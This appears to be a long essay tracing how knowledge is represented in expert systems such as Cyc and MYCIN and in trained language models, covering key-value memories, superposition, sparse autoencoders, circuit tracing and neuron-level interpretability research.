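|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts about Curie | (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Texts ending in "born in" | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Recipes | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total, weighted by strength | | | 6 | 8 | 6 |

The strength is the dot product of the input and the key. For the recipe memory it is −2 + 0.5 = −1.5, which f turns into 0. Adding the scores of the other two memories gives "Warsaw" the highest total, 8. If these were the model's final scores for the three words, "Warsaw" would have a probability of about 79%.

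The top word for the active Curie memory is "radium", and the top word for the active births memory is "London". The layer gets the right answer, "Warsaw", only by combining the two, so no single row corresponds to the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw).

Geva and colleagues found that this was usual in a model with 16 layers and 4,096 memories in each. A typical input activated hundreds of memories per layer, and in about 68% of cases or more, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual memory.

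To learn what the keys respond to, they also collected the 25 sentence beginnings that most strongly activated each of 160 randomly chosen keys, and asked graduate students to describe any pattern that occurred in at least three. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the lower layers might respond to texts that end in "substitutes", and one in the upper layers to texts about television shows. But the students found 3.6 patterns per key on average, so many of these memories have no single meaning that an engineer could use as a label.

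The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues checked whether the word a memory's value ranked highest was the next word in the text that activated that memory most strongly. In the upper layers, the two matched up to 3.5% of the time. That is thousands of times better than chance (0.0004%), but a table in which each key retrieves its fact would match far more often.

In 2023 Geva, Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues traced how models recall facts about a named subject. Early feed-forward layers gather many attributes of the subject at the position of its name, and later attention layers pick out the one needed to answer the question. On this account, a fact depends on a sequence of steps across several layers, and some of it may be in the attention layers' own weights. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that people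 could interpret feed-forward memories almost as well as the features from a second network trained to extract them. The key-value description remains useful for the arithmetic of a layer, although the word "memory" suggests that facts are stored more tidily than they are.

### Rival explanations

The most common explanation for the decline of hand-built knowledge is that it took too much labour. Halevy and colleagues point to Project Halo, which encoded knowledge from a chemistry textbook and reasoned with it well, but cost $10,000 per page. At that price, encoding the trillion pages then on the web would have cost $10 quadrillion. The 2,000 person-years spent on Cyc also fit this explanation.

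But labour wasn't the only problem. Programs learned to extract triples for a few cents each, and knowledge graphs grew to billions of facts, yet adding facts didn't enable any of these graphs to translate a letter or work out what a pronoun refers to. Language models also depend on a vast amount of human labour, but people had already done most of it for other reasons. The European institutions, for example, needed translations every day, whether or not anyone would train a program on them.

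Brittleness is a less convincing explanation, because the learned systems that took over were brittle too. When Lenat and Marcus asked ChatGPT about *Romeo and Juliet* in 2023, they got one answer that Romeo kills himself at the end, and then another that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Such errors have become much rarer, but language models were popular well before that. How the systems failed probably mattered more. An expert system with no rule for a case may produce nothing useful, whereas a translation with one wrong word is still mostly usable.

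Another possibility is that much of what people know can't be stated precisely. Cyc's team needed six readings to formalise a remark about the small wings of grebes, and nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face. This would explain why detailed ontologies lasted in medicine and biology, where experts had already agreed on definitions, and why explicit rules did worst in speech and vision. However, this explanation is hard to separate from the labour explanation. A trained network is a finite list of numbers, so in one sense people can write its knowledge down, but the numbers aren't separate, named statements, and turning them into such statements might take unlimited work.

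Weak incentives help explain why so few websites published triples, but they explain little about translation or Cyc. Governments and companies badly wanted good translations in the 1980s and paid for several large projects based on intermediate languages, and Cyc also had steady funding.

Secrecy explains even less. It kept outsiders from learning what Cyc could do and may have lost the project allies. But ARPA tested Pangloss alongside its rivals and published the scores, and W3C's Semantic Web standards were open to everyone, yet neither project did better as a result. Today's leading AI companies also keep their models' weights secret, and people still use the models.

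### The Bitter Lesson

The remaining explanation is growing computing power. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. Building in what researchers know helps for a while, but then progress stalls, while others succeed with search or learning on a much larger scale. In speech recognition, for instance, programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did far more computation.

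Sutton's other cases are chess, Go and computer vision. His conclusion also covers knowledge bases, though he doesn't discuss them. He thinks that the contents of minds are endlessly complex and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents. Cyc's ontologists had spent decades writing axioms about these things.

Faster computers were available to everyone, but learning gained more from them. Inference engines for expressive languages gained little, because their work can double with each additional item. A learning program can use a faster machine to train a larger model on more text, and doing so kept improving results.

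But computation also needs data. Halevy and colleagues describe a program that removed unwanted objects from photographs and filled the gap with pieces of other photographs. The algorithm did poorly with thousands of photographs to draw on but well with millions. Sutton's essay says little about data, perhaps because a program can generate its own by playing Go against itself, but the facts of Curie's life can't be generated that way.

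Some replies to Sutton point out how much people still build into learning systems. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, noted in 2019 that vision networks depend on convolution, a human-invented design that lets them recognise an object wherever it appears in an image. A year before Sutton's essay, Marcus had made a similar argument about DeepMind's Go programs, whose designers gave them the rules and a method for searching through possible moves. Sutton accepts convolution and counts search among his general methods, so the dispute is partly about what counts as human knowledge. Either way, these examples give little support to Cyc's approach, because convolution and tree search are ways of processing information and contain no assertions such as "people love their children".

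Sutton is also less sure than many of his readers that language models confirm the lesson. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people cite the essay to justify making these models ever larger. Sutton answered that language models use massive computation but are also a way of "putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually.

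If he is right about language models, they have more in common with Cyc than the usual story suggests, because both get their knowledge from people. The most important difference seems to be that Cyc needed people to restate that knowledge in a formal language, while language models can learn from ordinary text. This combines what is right in several of the explanations. People had already written an enormous amount of text, much of its content is too vague or would take too much work to formalise, and by the 2010s computers were fast enough to learn from the text directly.

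Halevy and colleagues got much of this right in 2009, but they advised researchers to rely on words and word combinations instead of learned abstract representations, which they considered "hard to learn or validate". Neural networks later learned such representations very well, although validating them is still hard.

### What buyers and benchmarks left out

The move to learned representations had three main drawbacks. Engineers could no longer trace where each fact came from, because training adds all the corrections together. They also couldn't fix one fact by editing one line. In the made-up layer above, lowering the score for "Warsaw" in the Curie memory would affect every text about Curie, including those about her schooling there. Finally, they couldn't print a list of the facts the system had stored.

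Lenat and Marcus give an example of what losing the sources meant. A doctor who got a surprising answer from ChatGPT asked it for a reference. ChatGPT cited a real journal and real researchers, but the article didn't exist. Cyc could give the source of each assertion it used, but few people ever had access to it.

The tests that decided which approach was winning rarely measured how easily developers could explain or correct a system's output. ARPA's evaluators scored translations for comprehension, fluency and adequacy, but not for whether a developer could find out why Pangloss had chosen a word, or correct it without breaking something else. *Jeopardy!* rewards fast, correct responses, and pronoun puzzles are scored on the answer, however a program reaches it.

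Correct facts can have little effect on a translation system's score. Automatic metrics usually compare the system's output with a human reference translation. Kim and colleagues changed the names in the references, for example by attributing a Vicente Siso painting to Pablo Picasso. A widely used metric that counts matching strings of characters then gave the same machine translation a higher score 98% of the time. Even the best metric they tested did so 23% of the time. A developer who relied on such scores would have had little reason to prefer a system that kept track of who painted what.

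Most buyers also cared more about getting a usable translation quickly than about being able to trace it to its source. Hutchins describes early users who put up with poor translations because they needed the information quickly, and later ones who wanted instant translations of emails and web pages.

Professional translators were an exception. From the early 1990s, companies sold them translation memories, databases of sentences that people had already translated. When a similar sentence comes up, the translator sees the earlier translation and can reuse it, change it or correct the stored entry. Translators paid for this because they were responsible for the final text. Chaudhri and colleagues suggest that people also need inspectable rules for calculating income tax, where someone may likewise have to justify the result.

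## How readable explicit knowledge was in practice

Someone who has to justify a translation or a tax bill may want to inspect the rule behind it, but this only helps if they can tell what the rule does. Advocates of explicit knowledge tended to assume they could, because an assertion can look much like an English sentence. Some people who built or studied such systems came to see this resemblance as part of the problem.

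### A rule without its names

Drew McDermott's 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* attacked the habit among AI researchers of naming parts of a program after what they hope those parts will do. He wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He advised calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believed that it carried out some part of understanding.

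McDermott recommended the same test for stored knowledge. The essay *Truly Part of You* gives his example of a program that contains the statement IS-A(HAPPINESS, STATE-OF-MIND). Renaming STATE-OF-MIND to G1073 gives IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which he thought "looks much more dubious".

An early mistake by Cyc shows what he was worried about. According to a 2001 magazine article, Cyc concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. Its developers had entered the fact that bronze remains bronze whether it is solid or liquid, and Cyc applied this to the statue as well. A simplified version of the bronze rule might be:

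If (x, made of, bronze) and (y, melted down from, x), then (y, made of, bronze).

With new names, it becomes:

If (x, G0101, G0102) and (y, G0103, x), then (y, G0101, G0102).

This could equally be a rule that copies of French texts are in French, or that the children of people called Smith are called Smith. An inference engine treats all three alike, because it only checks whether the symbols match. A reader who sees the word "statue" also remembers that melting destroys a statue, but nobody had entered that into Cyc.

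The test shows how much of a reader's understanding comes from the knowledge base rather than from what they already know. It doesn't show that symbols are meaningless. Other assertions about G0102 would narrow down what it could be, especially if they included numbers, such as a melting point of about 950 °C. With enough assertions, bronze might be the only thing that fits. Wikidata already uses arbitrary identifiers and adds labels for people to read.

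Cyc's developers also wrote English descriptions for many terms. The one for "Philosopher" explained that most philosophers today are academics or professionals, but that a significant number are not. Such a description was helpful to an auditor, but the inference engine couldn't use the information unless somebody also wrote it in Cyc's formal language. An auditor who relied on the descriptions might therefore overestimate what Cyc could infer.

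According to Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, McDermott spent three pages on the misuse of "is a". The phrase has at least two meanings. Socrates is a human, and "human" is a species, but Socrates is not a species. Cyc used separate relations, with different rules, for membership in a class and for a class that falls under a broader class. Renaming the two relations throughout the system would preserve that difference, so here the meaning doesn't depend on the English words.

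*Truly Part of You* also proposes testing whether a system could recover a fact after somebody deleted it. A program that only stores "seven plus six is thirteen" couldn't, but one that can add would work it out again. Cyc passed this test for conclusions it could derive. For example, it could use a rule about Canadian provinces to conclude again that Manitoba is a political subdivision of Canada, but it couldn't recover the rule itself.

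### What MYCIN could not explain

William Clancey joined the team behind MYCIN, Stanford's expert system for choosing antibiotics, in 1975. He labelled his printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows". In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he thought a more accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know".

He changed his mind partly because of an attempt to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. The program could print any rule it was using in fairly plain English, so the rules looked like ready-made teaching material. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes how little these printouts could explain.

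One MYCIN rule was "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." Tetracycline builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth, but the rule base didn't include this explanation. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when an infection is likely to kill the child, but MYCIN had no way to weigh one danger against the other. In his 1993 reflections, Clancey gives the age as seven instead of eight, and a reader couldn't tell from the rule itself which is right.

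Other rules had similar gaps. Wallis and Shortliffe mention one that recommended combining carbenicillin with an aminoglycoside, another type of antibiotic. The rule left out the reason, which is that the two drugs make each other more effective against serious *Pseudomonas* infections.

When Clancey and his colleagues asked the doctors to justify rules they followed every day, the doctors often couldn't, or answered slowly and tentatively. Some of the explanations they taught were also false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists had discredited this explanation, but it was still a good way to remember the rule.

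It's also hard to say when an explanation is complete. Explaining the tetracycline rule leads to tooth discolouration, then to how the drug binds in bone, and soon to the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that people are satisfied once an explanation reaches something familiar, and few patients need to hear why black teeth are undesirable. But different people find different things familiar, so no single stored explanation would suit both a patient and a pharmacologist.

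MYCIN's rules could mislead even a reader who knew the medicine. One of them concluded that the bacterium *Diplococcus pneumoniae*, or less probably *E. coli*, might be causing a patient's meningitis. It had five conditions:

| Condition | Why the authors included it |
|---|---|
| The infection is meningitis | To set the context and make MYCIN establish this first |
| Only circumstantial evidence is available | Same |
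| The meningitis is bacterial | Same |
| The patient is over 17 | To avoid asking whether a child is an alcoholic |
| The patient is an alcoholic | This is the medical evidence |

The condition about age was there to keep MYCIN from asking a silly question, although it looks like a claim that the disease affects adults differently. The order of the five conditions makes no logical difference, but it determined the order in which MYCIN asked its questions. The rule was therefore partly a statement about medicine and partly a set of instructions for running an interview, and a reader could not tell from its form which part was which.

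MYCIN couldn't explain this order. It also tried competing rules in the order people had entered them, which was often the only reason it asked one question before another. A student who looked for a diagnostic strategy in the sequence of questions could have mistaken the order of entry for one.

The numbers were ambiguous too. The rule gave *Diplococcus* a certainty of 0.3. According to Clancey, such numbers reflected both how likely a disease was and how important it was to consider when choosing the treatment, so an unlikely but deadly infection could get a higher number than its probability alone would justify. Some words also changed meaning over time, such as "significance", which came to cover both evidence of infection and the absence of contamination in a sample. Some basic facts were missing from the rules, such as that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

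Clancey and his colleagues repaired some of this with a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection. Its explanation for the rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into their lungs and have weaker defences against infection. The team also built a new version, NEOMYCIN, which kept medical facts separate from the strategy for using them. But untangling the old rules took many hours with the people who had written them. Somebody also had to enter the knowledge for good explanations, which made the knowledge acquisition bottleneck worse.

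By 1993 Clancey also doubted that a better format alone could make a system transparent. He thought a "glass box" depended on how well a design fit the practices of the people who used it. He wanted students to learn who had drawn up a classification of diseases, what it glossed over and how doctors settled disagreements about it. He also wished he had given students the original MYCIN and challenged them to find real cases where it failed and explain why. This would be a good exercise for auditors too, because a list of rules doesn't include the cases its writers forgot.

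### Marks for explaining

Project Halo, the chemistry project that Halevy and colleagues cited for its high cost, tested systems on answering new questions and justifying each answer in a form people could read. Vulcan, Paul Allen's company, had three teams formalise about 70 pages of an advanced-placement chemistry syllabus, which covers first-year university material taught in American high schools. One team, Cycorp, received about $700,000. In a 2004 article, Noah Friedland and colleagues reported that all three systems performed about as well as the median human.

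It makes sense to mark the two tasks separately, because a correct derivation can be a poor explanation. An inference engine may need one step to establish that a mass is a quantity and another to establish that a quantity has a unit. A chemistry student doesn't need these steps, and might overlook the one step that contains the chemistry among them.

### Cyc at full size

Cyc had far more to read than MYCIN. By 2010 it had more than 20,000 microtheories, some of them 50 levels down in the hierarchy. Lenat and Marcus gave half that number for 2023, so the two figures may count different things.

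Conesa, Storey and Sugumaran wrote in 2010 that it was difficult to work out how these contexts were related in the research edition of Cyc. Every microtheory was linked directly to the most general one, even if it also belonged much further down the hierarchy. The microtheory for general facts about clothing, for example, came under the one for general facts about manufactured objects, but was also linked directly to the top.

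This is partly why ontologists needed minutes to place a single assertion, and an auditor has to solve the same problem in reverse. An auditor who finds "There are Jedi" in Cyc learns little without knowing which context it is in and which other contexts inherit from that one. Someone searching for false statements could easily find one that was correct in its context.

Some of Cyc's behaviour may not have come from readable assertions. Cyc's published design included special-purpose reasoners, but people who claimed to have worked at Cycorp have described a less orderly system. Their accounts, posted in online discussions and mostly under pseudonyms, are unverified.

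The most detailed account is by catpolice, who reported having worked at Cycorp for a few years. Catpolice wrote that common-sense knowledge did contribute to the reasoning, but that much of what Cyc produced for clients came from algorithms that programmers had written by hand, either in the inference engine or in the ontology. When programmers had a demonstration the next day, they sometimes built the answer in directly. Lenat reportedly believed that Cyc had derived such answers from general principles, and was confused when similar problems turned out to be hard.

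catpolice also spent whole days looking through large systems that duplicated one another, written as much as 20 years apart, with no indication of which ones still worked. But the account isn't simply hostile. It praises some of Cycorp's advances in inference, and says that certain clients found Cyc enormously useful for tracing connections among large numbers of people. A commenter who had worked on Cyc in the late 1980s remembered being put off by some arbitrary choices in the knowledge base, but later came to value the project again.

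The claims about hand-built algorithms are plausible, since Lenat's own papers describe adding a new reasoner when Cyc was too slow. Outsiders can't tell how often programmers went further and wrote code for a single answer. If they put such an algorithm in the ontology, an auditor would see sensibly named assertions that were really steps in a program, much like MYCIN's condition about age. If they put it in the inference engine, an auditor could read every assertion in Cyc without finding it.

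### What a trace can show

Despite these problems, explicit systems let people do things that would be very hard with a phrase table or a neural network. MYCIN's developers had a practical reason to want a program that could explain its actions. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and other users are more likely to accept such a program.

In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether a patient, J. Smith, was a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. The doctor typed WHY three times and got this chain of reasons:

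1. If Smith is not a compromised host, Smith is not immunosuppressed.
2. If Smith is not immunosuppressed, Smith has not received steroids.
3. If Smith is receiving steroids, *E. coli* and two other bacteria are possible causes of the meningitis.

The doctor then answered no. MYCIN concluded with complete certainty that Smith had not received steroids, although the doctor had never been asked about them. When the doctor later questioned this, MYCIN identified the rule and the answer it had used. This explanation is valuable because the conclusion could be wrong. A doctor unaware of a steroid prescription might well have answered no, and can now see that MYCIN ruled out steroids because of that answer.

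Ontology tools can do something similar for a much larger set of statements. Given a conclusion, they look for a minimal set of statements that implies it, meaning a set from which nothing can be removed without losing the conclusion. Take the dog who became mayor of Sunol:

1. Bosco is a dog.
2. Bosco was a mayor.
3. Every mayor is a person.
4. No dog is a person.
5. Sunol is in California.

These statements contradict one another. A simple program can find which ones are responsible by removing them one at a time and checking whether the contradiction remains. Removing statement 5 doesn't resolve it, so the program leaves that statement out. Removing any of the others does, so the program puts each of them back and ends up with statements 1 to 4. In an ontology with 100,000 statements, this method would need 100,000 checks, though practical tools take shortcuts. An editor then has only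 four statements to read.

The program can't determine which of the four statements is wrong, so the editor has to decide. Deleting statement 2 would remove the contradiction, as would correcting statement 3, but deleting it would also remove a true fact about Bosco. Still, choosing among four statements is much easier than searching the whole ontology for the cause.

A conclusion can also have several minimal sets. If an argument has ten steps, and either of two assertions is enough to support each step, the conclusion has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets. An editor can retract the conclusion without reading them all, by deleting both assertions behind any one step. If the editor deletes only one assertion, the conclusion still follows, which could wrongly suggest that the assertion played no part in it.

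This method is reliable only if the inference engine finds everything that follows, and Cyc's didn't. With default rules, the conclusion that Pingu flies can also depend on a missing statement about penguins, which wouldn't appear in any list of the assertions Cyc used.

Of the three aims of an audit, explicit systems were best at showing whether a statement drove an answer, provided the answer came through the inference engine and the engine was complete. In that case, an auditor could delete statements and see exactly what changed. This test would not cover hand-written code outside the knowledge base.

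They could also meet the aim of tracing statements to their sources, if people had recorded those sources. But knowing who wrote a statement is different from knowing the reason for it. An auditor with a record of who wrote the tetracycline rule would have known whom to ask about it, which is useful only as long as that person is available and remembers.

Ontology and knowledge-graph projects only partly met the aim of letting people read what a system treats as true. Anyone with access could read a single assertion, and a specialist could usually work out what it meant in context. It was much harder to know what thousands of assertions meant together, and the English names in them made it easy for readers to think they had understood when they had not.

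## Finding and naming concepts inside trained networks

The names in MYCIN's rules and Cyc's assertions could mislead readers, but they gave readers a place to start. A trained network comes without names, so researchers have to decide which of its numbers belong together, guess what each group represents, and test the guess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps decomposition, description and validation. Most of the disagreement in the field has been about decomposition.

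### One neuron, several jobs

The most obvious units in a network are its neurons. In a language model's feed-forward layers, each neuron is one of the key-value memories described earlier. But many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

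According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving each concept a direction that combines several neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced the effect in tiny networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained one to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were active most of the time, but stored additional ones at angles to one another when each was rarely active.

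An even smaller example has two neurons and three features:

| Text about | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 | 0 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Each row is a direction, although neither neuron represents a single topic. The network measures a feature by taking the dot product of the current activations with that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. For a text about Poland, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become 1, 0 and 0, so two neurons can distinguish three topics.

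A biography of Marie Curie involves both Poland and chemistry, so its activations are the sum of the first two rows, (0.5, 0.87). Both features read as 0.5, half their proper strength. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. If all three topics occur together, the activations cancel out completely. But if each topic occurs independently in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts that involve any of them involve more than one, so the network gains a third feature with only rare interference.

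Neurons may become polysemantic even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each followed by its own word. If the neuron is on only in context A, the model predicts A's word perfectly, but in the other three contexts it can only give each of their words a probability of one third. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on in both A and B, the model gives two words equal probability in every context, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. When the team trained models with activations so sparse that superposition was impossible, the neurons were still hard to interpret.

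### Rewriting activations as features

If concepts are directions that cut across neurons, researchers have to find the directions without knowing what they represent. For this, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first half computes the strength of each feature, and its second half uses those strengths to rebuild the activations:

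$$f_i = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here x is the list of activations, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and dᵢ is its direction. The weights w and biases b are learned, as are the directions. Training lowers the loss

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and researchers choose λ to set the penalty's weight.

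The toy example shows why the penalty is necessary. The activations (1, 0) could come from Poland at strength 1. They could also come from Poland at strength 2 with chemistry and recipes at strength 1 each, because equal amounts of all three directions cancel out. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first. That choice is right only if the network uses few features at a time, which the method assumes.

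Bricken and colleagues applied this to a model with one layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion samples of its activations and mostly studied a dictionary of 4,096 features. Some of these features represented concepts that nobody had looked for. For example, three responded to base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. One seemed to respond more to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they decoded its examples and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text.

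To measure how much the dictionary captured, they replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how much worse the model predicted text. The loss increased 21% as much as it did when they removed the layer's output entirely, so they say the features recovered 79% of the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 features, trained with a weaker sparsity penalty, recovered 94.5%. They warn against taking these percentages too literally, because recovering the last few per cent may require a very large number of rare features. The score also doesn't measure whether anyone can understand the features.

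As a control, the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Some of its features responded to single words such as "file", but the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others. So patterns in the text alone don't explain the richer features in the trained model.

### Writing and scoring labels

Researchers can label a few hundred features by reading examples themselves. For dictionaries with millions of features, they use a language model. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the standard procedure:

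1. Collect passages that activate the feature at various strengths, including the strongest, and some random passages that don't activate it.
2. Ask a language model to describe what activates the feature.
3. Give a model the description and some new passages, and ask it to estimate how strongly each one activates the feature.
4. Compare the order of the estimates with the order of the true values. A score of 1 means that the orders match, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

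Averaging these scores can be misleading. Suppose that 9,990 features each respond to one pair of words and have perfect labels, while another 10, which nobody can interpret, account for most of the activity. If those 10 score zero, the average is still 0.999. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often.

Even a perfect score shows only that the label predicts when a feature is active. To find out what the feature does, researchers change its activation and observe the effect on the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues set the Arabic or base64 feature to zero, the model became less likely to predict the corresponding text. They also fixed features at a high value, and the model generated text that matched their labels.

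### From Dallas to Austin

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to connect features, since labelling them doesn't explain how a model gets from one fact to another. The researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the output of the feed-forward layers from their input. They can then replace the model's neurons with the transcoder's features, which gives them a replacement model that is easier to read.

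Researchers draw a graph for a single prompt, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible next words. The number on each connection is the strength of the earlier feature times the weight that connects it to the later one. If a "Texas" feature has strength 2 and the weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.3, the connection contributes 0.6. Extra nodes represent what the replacement model gets wrong. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the least important nodes, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then group similar features by hand.

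*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". An inference engine could derive that answer from two triples, one placing Dallas in Texas and the other identifying Austin as the capital of Texas. The model might instead have simply learned to associate "Dallas" and "capital" with "Austin".

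The graph contained both routes. There was a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, but "Dallas" features also activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin". Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original:

| Intervention | What the model then answered |
|---|---|
| Suppress the "Dallas" features | Other state capitals |
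| Suppress the "say a capital" features | Things that aren't capitals |
| Replace the "Texas" features with "California" ones | Sacramento |

The "California" features came from a similar prompt about Oakland. The last test is the most convincing because it predicts one specific new answer, whereas suppressing features could have disrupted the model in ways that had little to do with their labels.

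Lindsey and colleagues selected their examples from successful cases, and estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The replacement model's predictions can also differ substantially from the original's. For a smaller model, Ameisen and colleagues found that the replacement and the original agreed on the most likely next piece of text for 50% of prompts. That test left out the easiest prompts, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what information moved from one word to another but not why.

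Each graph covers only one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) explain in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that superposition makes it hard to draw a graph for the whole model, because some of the weights between features are a by-product of interference. An auditor can therefore learn how the model reached "Austin" from this wording without knowing whether it would use the same steps with a different wording.

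### A test against simple probes

Nobody has a list of the true features in a language model, so researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's dictionary against one. Smith and colleagues instead tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising harmful user requests. They compared the autoencoders with a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction in the activations from labelled examples.

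The training set had 4,046 prompts. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's safety training) that weren't in the training set. The test also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question. The researchers expected the autoencoder to do better on these unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

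They found the opposite. The linear probe scored above 0.999, meaning it almost always rated a harmful request higher than a harmless one. The best single feature didn't fit even the training data well. Combining about 20 features fixed that but still did worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. A probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data, so the reconstruction left out some of the relevant information.

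The autoencoder did help the researchers find a mistake in the experiment. In an early version, one of the best features for separating the two kinds of request seemed to respond to question marks, because only the harmless examples included questions. The researchers fixed the data for both methods. This probably helped the probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut without anyone noticing. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) shows that simpler methods can find such flaws too. It also compares classifiers on many datasets and reports no consistent advantage for those based on autoencoders.

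It's unclear why the autoencoder did worse than the probe. It may have learned the model's concepts badly, or harmful intent may not be one of those concepts, in which case the probe found a useful mixture of many others. The reason hardly matters to someone who wants to detect harmful requests. But a probe can only detect concepts people have already thought of and labelled, so it couldn't have revealed the third base64 feature.

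Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research a lower priority after this. Later that year, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the team's leader, Nanda (2025), described a broader move from trying to understand a model completely to working on safety tasks where researchers can measure progress.

### Back to neurons

Other researchers wondered whether the second network was necessary. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* raised the possibility in 2025 that it was not. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) then found that feed-forward neurons gave descriptions as sparse as those from autoencoders, and traced circuits directly through the neurons.

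Cammarata made the boldest argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, from the image network InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to be spread over a set of dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks this was a misreading, because nothing later in the network reads out that combination.

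InceptionV1's last layer had seemed full of neurons that responded to arbitrary mixtures of things. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for all kinds of car, instead of neurons that mixed unrelated things. This is good evidence that superposition didn't cause the mixed neurons in InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more concepts to represent.

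For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the way of counting have all changed since then. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also detected "do it yourself". Cammarata treats this as natural growth into a related job, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on such choices and on how many weak activations one includes.

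Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated that neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

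That test is fairly easy. The label "chemistry" would score well for a neuron that responds only to radioactivity, because few random passages are about either. In a harder test, the real neuron was switched off and a model used the description to simulate it word by word. The simulation repaired 73% of the damage that a simulation could have repaired. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are polysemantic.

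The sparsity figure came from a single model, so inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 others. The test allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each piece of text:

| Family of models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
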